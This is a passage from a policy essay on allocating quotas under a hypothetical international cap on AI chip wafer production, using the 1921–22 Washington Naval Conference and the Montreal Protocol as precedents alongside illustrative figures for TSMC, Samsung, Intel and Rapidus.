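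*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to check plants' claimed capacity. It also proposes auditing inventories and recording each transfer of components. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking new chips from fabrication to installation. These systems could supply good figures once they were running, but for a year that was already over, negotiators would have to rely on invoices, customs declarations and company accounts. The advantage of these documents is that companies produced them before they expected quotas.

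The number of good chips shipped seems the best measure for a past year, with each design converted into wafers at a fixed rate. Spoiled wafers would then not count toward a company's baseline. Companies still struggling with defects, probably including Intel and Rapidus, would prefer to count wafer starts.

A baseline measured in computing power would match the cap's purpose more closely, but it would credit foundries for their customers' designs, which would favour TSMC. Basing it on manufacturing tools or capacity would help companies with new plants, but would also reward them for building more, as in OPEC+.

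### Unfinished plants and the battleship Mutsu

A chip plant takes years to build, so any cutoff date would leave some plants half finished. The United States, Britain and Japan had the same problem with battleships at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where they agreed to end an expensive building race.

The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The three countries would scrap the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building and start no new ones for ten years. The plan based their relative strength on their existing fleets, including the work already done on unfinished ships. The Australian Press Association took this to mean that a half-built ship counted as half a ship.

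Hughes wrote in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, published by the U.S. Department of State, that by this measure the ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese fleet was closer to 10 to 5 than 10 to 6. He offered Japan 10 to 6 "to be very liberal".

Counting unfinished ships suited the United States. It had already spent $332 million on 15 of them, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* by New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922). The American plan would scrap all 15, but the work done on them supported the American claim to a larger share.

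Naval experts from the three countries compared their calculations and found no important difference in the figures, as Hughes recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). They disagreed about whether ships under construction should count, and better inspections could not have settled that question.

The hardest case was the Japanese battleship Mutsu. Hughes's plan listed it for scrapping as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied, correctly, that the navy had already commissioned it. It had done so on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened. British records suggest that Japan hadn't brought completion forward to beat the conference, since in February the British government had expected the ship to be complete by the middle of the year (Hansard, 1921).

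Japan refused to give up Mutsu, and by 30 November the talks were deadlocked. Hughes then warned that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would "have to build", according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The final bargain let all three countries have more modern ships than Hughes had proposed. The tonnages come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

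| Country | Extra modern ships | Older ships given up in return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu (33,800 tons) | Settsu |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia (65,200 tons) | North Dakota and Delaware (40,000 tons) |
| Britain | Two new ships (up to 70,000 tons) | Four battleships (91,500 tons) |

The dispute over one ship therefore led to five extra modern battleships, totaling up to 169,000 tons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, the two American ships were meant to preserve the 5:5:3 ratio. The countries scrapped more old ships in exchange, and Britain's total tonnage fell. But Salmond expected Britain's two new ships to be among the three most powerful warships in the world.

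Chip negotiators could easily make similar concessions. If Samsung's quota rose from 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month to make room for an unfinished plant, and every other company demanded and received the same percentage increase, the cap would rise from 100,000 to about 183,000.

Britain also got credit for four large battlecruisers it had ordered a few weeks before the conference. Navy General Board describes the order as purely a bargaining move, because the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. Hughes's plan nevertheless counted them as 172,000 tons of new ships that Britain would give up. A chipmaker could get similar credit by announcing a plant it didn't expect to build.

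The Montreal Protocol handled unfinished plants more carefully. A developed country could add a plant's production to its 1986 baseline only if the plant was under construction or contract before the treaty was signed. National legislation from before 1987 also had to provide for the plant, and the country had to finish it by the end of 1990. The added production could not raise the country's annual consumption per person above a set limit.

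Negotiators could apply similar tests to chip plants by requiring construction contracts and tool orders dated before the cutoff, then withdrawing the credit if a plant opened late or smaller than planned. This would exclude most projects that exist only on paper, but companies would still have a reason to finish plants even if the cap left little room for their output.

A promise to build is a much weaker test. RCR Wireless' *US mulls 1:1 chip production rule* describes a US proposal that would require chipmakers to match their customers' imports with American production or face tariffs. Companies that pledged new plants would get credit for them before they opened. Analysts warned that the rule would be hard to enforce and could favour companies that already had US plants.

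### A standstill during the talks

Governments could also freeze new capacity until they reached an agreement. A ban on starting new plants would have little effect on output in the meantime, since plants take three to five years to build and reach full production. A freeze on installing new tools would work sooner, and governments could enforce it through the few companies that make the tools. But it would not stop foundries from switching existing lines from phone chips to AI chips, so governments would still need an early reference year.

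A standstill should take effect as soon as governments announce it, because any notice gives companies time to rush to add capacity. Hughes proposed letting countries finish cruisers and other smaller warships only if they had begun building them by 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke. His plan also barred navies from making parts for replacement ships before they had authorised the ships. A chip standstill would need a similar rule for tools that companies had bought and stored.

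The Washington treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new naval bases or expanding repair facilities in listed territories across much of the Pacific, but it let them replace worn-out equipment. The same exception would be riskier for chip plants, because a new tool can often process more wafers than the one it replaces. Negotiators would have to limit a plant's total capacity, not just its number of tools.

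A standstill would also have to cover the other stages of production. The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and navies began building large new cruisers that cost about $10 million each. By the time governments prepared for further talks in Geneva, Britain had 14 of them, according to Time. If a standstill covered only wafer plants, companies could expand packaging and memory production, then quickly turn stored processors into accelerators if the talks failed.

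Standstills are expensive for companies with plants close to opening. Leaving a $25 billion plant idle for a year would cost its owner about $2.5 billion at a 10% cost of capital, plus the lost profits on its chips. A standstill would hurt Rapidus more than TSMC, which could keep selling chips from its existing plants while its rivals waited. It would therefore need an end date, because otherwise TSMC might benefit from slow talks.

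Governments that found a freeze too costly could at least share information. Kilcrease and Gertz, in *Public Comments 301 Investigation on Structural Excess Capacity*, propose that governments notify one another of the incentives they offer for producing older types of chips. A similar system for AI wafers could include new plants and tool orders. This would help negotiators notice a race to build capacity, though it wouldn't stop one.

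### Auctions, equal shares and fees

Negotiators could avoid baselines by auctioning quotas. At the invented quota rent of $5,000 a wafer used earlier, a cap of 100,000 wafers a month would create $6 billion of rent a year, and an auction would send most of it to governments. TSMC might still buy most of the quotas because it already has the customers and plants, so the auction would need a limit on how much quota one company could hold.

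An auction would make all producers pay for quota they could otherwise get free, so all would probably object. Governments would also have to agree on who received the money. If each country auctioned its own national quota, it would still want a larger national baseline, so governments rather than companies would race to enlarge their baselines. A single international auction would avoid this, as long as countries did not divide the proceeds according to their output.

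Equal shares would also remove the value of past output. In the earlier example, each of the four companies would get 25,000 wafers a month, although TSMC made 92,000 and Rapidus only 500. Rapidus could not use most of its quota for years. If it could sell the surplus, TSMC would probably buy it, and Rapidus would profit from quota it never used. Equal shares would encourage companies to split up or set up new producers to claim several shares.

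US officials have considered a similar rule for buyers. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports a plan to let each Chinese company buy up to 75,000 H200s. Comparable AMD chips would count towards the same limit, so a company couldn't exceed it by changing suppliers. But officials would still have to decide when two related companies count as one buyer.

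A regulator could keep free allocation but remove most of the reward for gaming by charging a fee on each wafer of quota. In the earlier Samsung example, a fee of about $4,300 would reduce the rent from $5,000 a wafer to $700, and Samsung would at best break even by switching wafers to build a record.

Governments can't know the rent in advance. If the fee is too low, companies still have a reason to race, and if it is too high, they leave quota unused and output falls below the cap. If companies traded quotas at public prices, governments could use those prices to adjust the fee each year. They also couldn't return the fee revenue to companies in proportion to their quotas, because that would restore the incentive to game the baseline.

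### Four rules compared

The four illustrative producers show how much the choice of rule could matter. In this example, TSMC grows quickly but its rivals grow faster, partly to gain quota. All figures are invented and are in AI wafers a month, and those for the year before the talks are the ones used earlier.

| Company | Output, year before talks | Output, first year of talks | Output, signing year | Capacity of unfinished plants |
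|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 92,000 | 110,000 | 128,000 | 47,000 |
| Samsung | 6,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 22,500 |
| Intel | 1,500 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Rapidus | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 125,000 | 160,000 | 90,000 |

Suppose the cap is 100,000 wafers a month and negotiators divide it in proportion to baselines. The three-year average uses all three years in the table. The capacity rule adds the planned capacity of unfinished plants to output in the signing year, assuming existing plants are running at full capacity.

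| Company | Quota, past year | Quota, three-year average | Quota, signing year | Quota, capacity with unfinished plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 92,000 | 85,714 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Samsung | 6,000 | 9,351 | 12,500 | 17,000 |
| Intel | 1,500 | 3,766 | 5,625 | 8,000 |
| Rapidus | 500 | 1,169 | 1,875 | 5,000 |

The past-year rule gives TSMC its largest quota and is also the hardest to game. If Samsung made 5,000 more wafers a month in the signing year, it would gain no quota under that rule, about 1,160 under the three-year average, and 2,650 under the signing-year rule.

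Under the capacity rule, another 5,000 wafers of unfinished capacity would raise Samsung's quota by about 1,630. This is less than it would gain from 5,000 more real wafers under the signing-year rule, because the total baseline is larger under the capacity rule. But a company can add much more capacity on paper than real output. Credit for another plant of 25,000 wafers a month would raise Samsung's quota by about 7,500.

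TSMC does worst under the capacity rule only because its rivals are building more relative to their size. It would keep 80% of the quota if its unfinished plants had four times the combined capacity of its rivals' unfinished plants. With nearly 20 plants under construction in 2026, TSMC might do better under this rule than the example suggests. Similarly, an early baseline date would favour its rivals if TSMC grew faster than they did during the talks.

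### Would the losers sign?

In this example, the cap would require the industry to cut output by 37.5% from its signing-year level. The signing-year rule would apply that percentage to every company. Under the past-year rule, TSMC would cut output by 28%, Samsung by 70%, and Intel and Rapidus by 83%. If companies had believed from the start that the early date would be used, the smaller ones would probably have expanded less and faced smaller cuts, but they would still have good reason to call the result unfair.

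The Washington conference suggests that a country may accept a smaller share than it asked for if the alternative is worse. Japan had publicly asked for just over 60% of the American and British tonnage. It accepted 60%, kept Mutsu, and got the freeze on American and British bases in much of the Pacific. Hughes said the only alternative to stopping at existing strength was to keep competing, and the United States could afford a longer race than its rivals.

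Companies that refused to join a chip agreement could also end up worse off. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends a presumption against sending chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. A chipmaker without new tools and spare parts would struggle to expand, whereas the UAE could leave OPEC+ and pump more oil from its own fields.

This threat would be more credible against some countries than others. South Korea depends on foreign lithography machines, but the United States and Japan make important chipmaking tools themselves and would help enforce any ban. Those two countries are unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves Intel and Rapidus with almost nothing.

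A promise to update quotas later might win over the smaller producers, but it would restart the race to build capacity. A fixed reserve for them would be safer. For example, negotiators could divide 90% of a cap of 100,000 wafers a month according to output in a past year and reserve the other 10,000 for the smaller producers, with 5,000 for Samsung, 3,000 for Intel and 2,000 for Rapidus.

| Company | Quota with the reserve | Quota under the signing-year rule |
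|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 82,800 | 80,000 |
| Samsung | 10,400 | 12,500 |
| Intel | 4,350 | 5,625 |
| Rapidus | 2,450 | 1,875 |

TSMC would get 9,200 fewer wafers of quota than under the past-year rule, but still more than under the signing-year rule. Samsung and Intel would get less than under the signing-year rule, but they would not have to pay for a capacity race to earn their quota. Hughes made a similar concession when he offered Japan a better ratio than its existing fleet justified, instead of letting it build more ships first.

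Governments would have to bargain over the size of the reserve, and companies might build capacity to strengthen their position. Negotiators could limit this buildup by announcing the reserve together with the reference year. South Korea would probably be the hardest to persuade, because Samsung has enough money to keep expanding and would lose the most quota compared with a later baseline.
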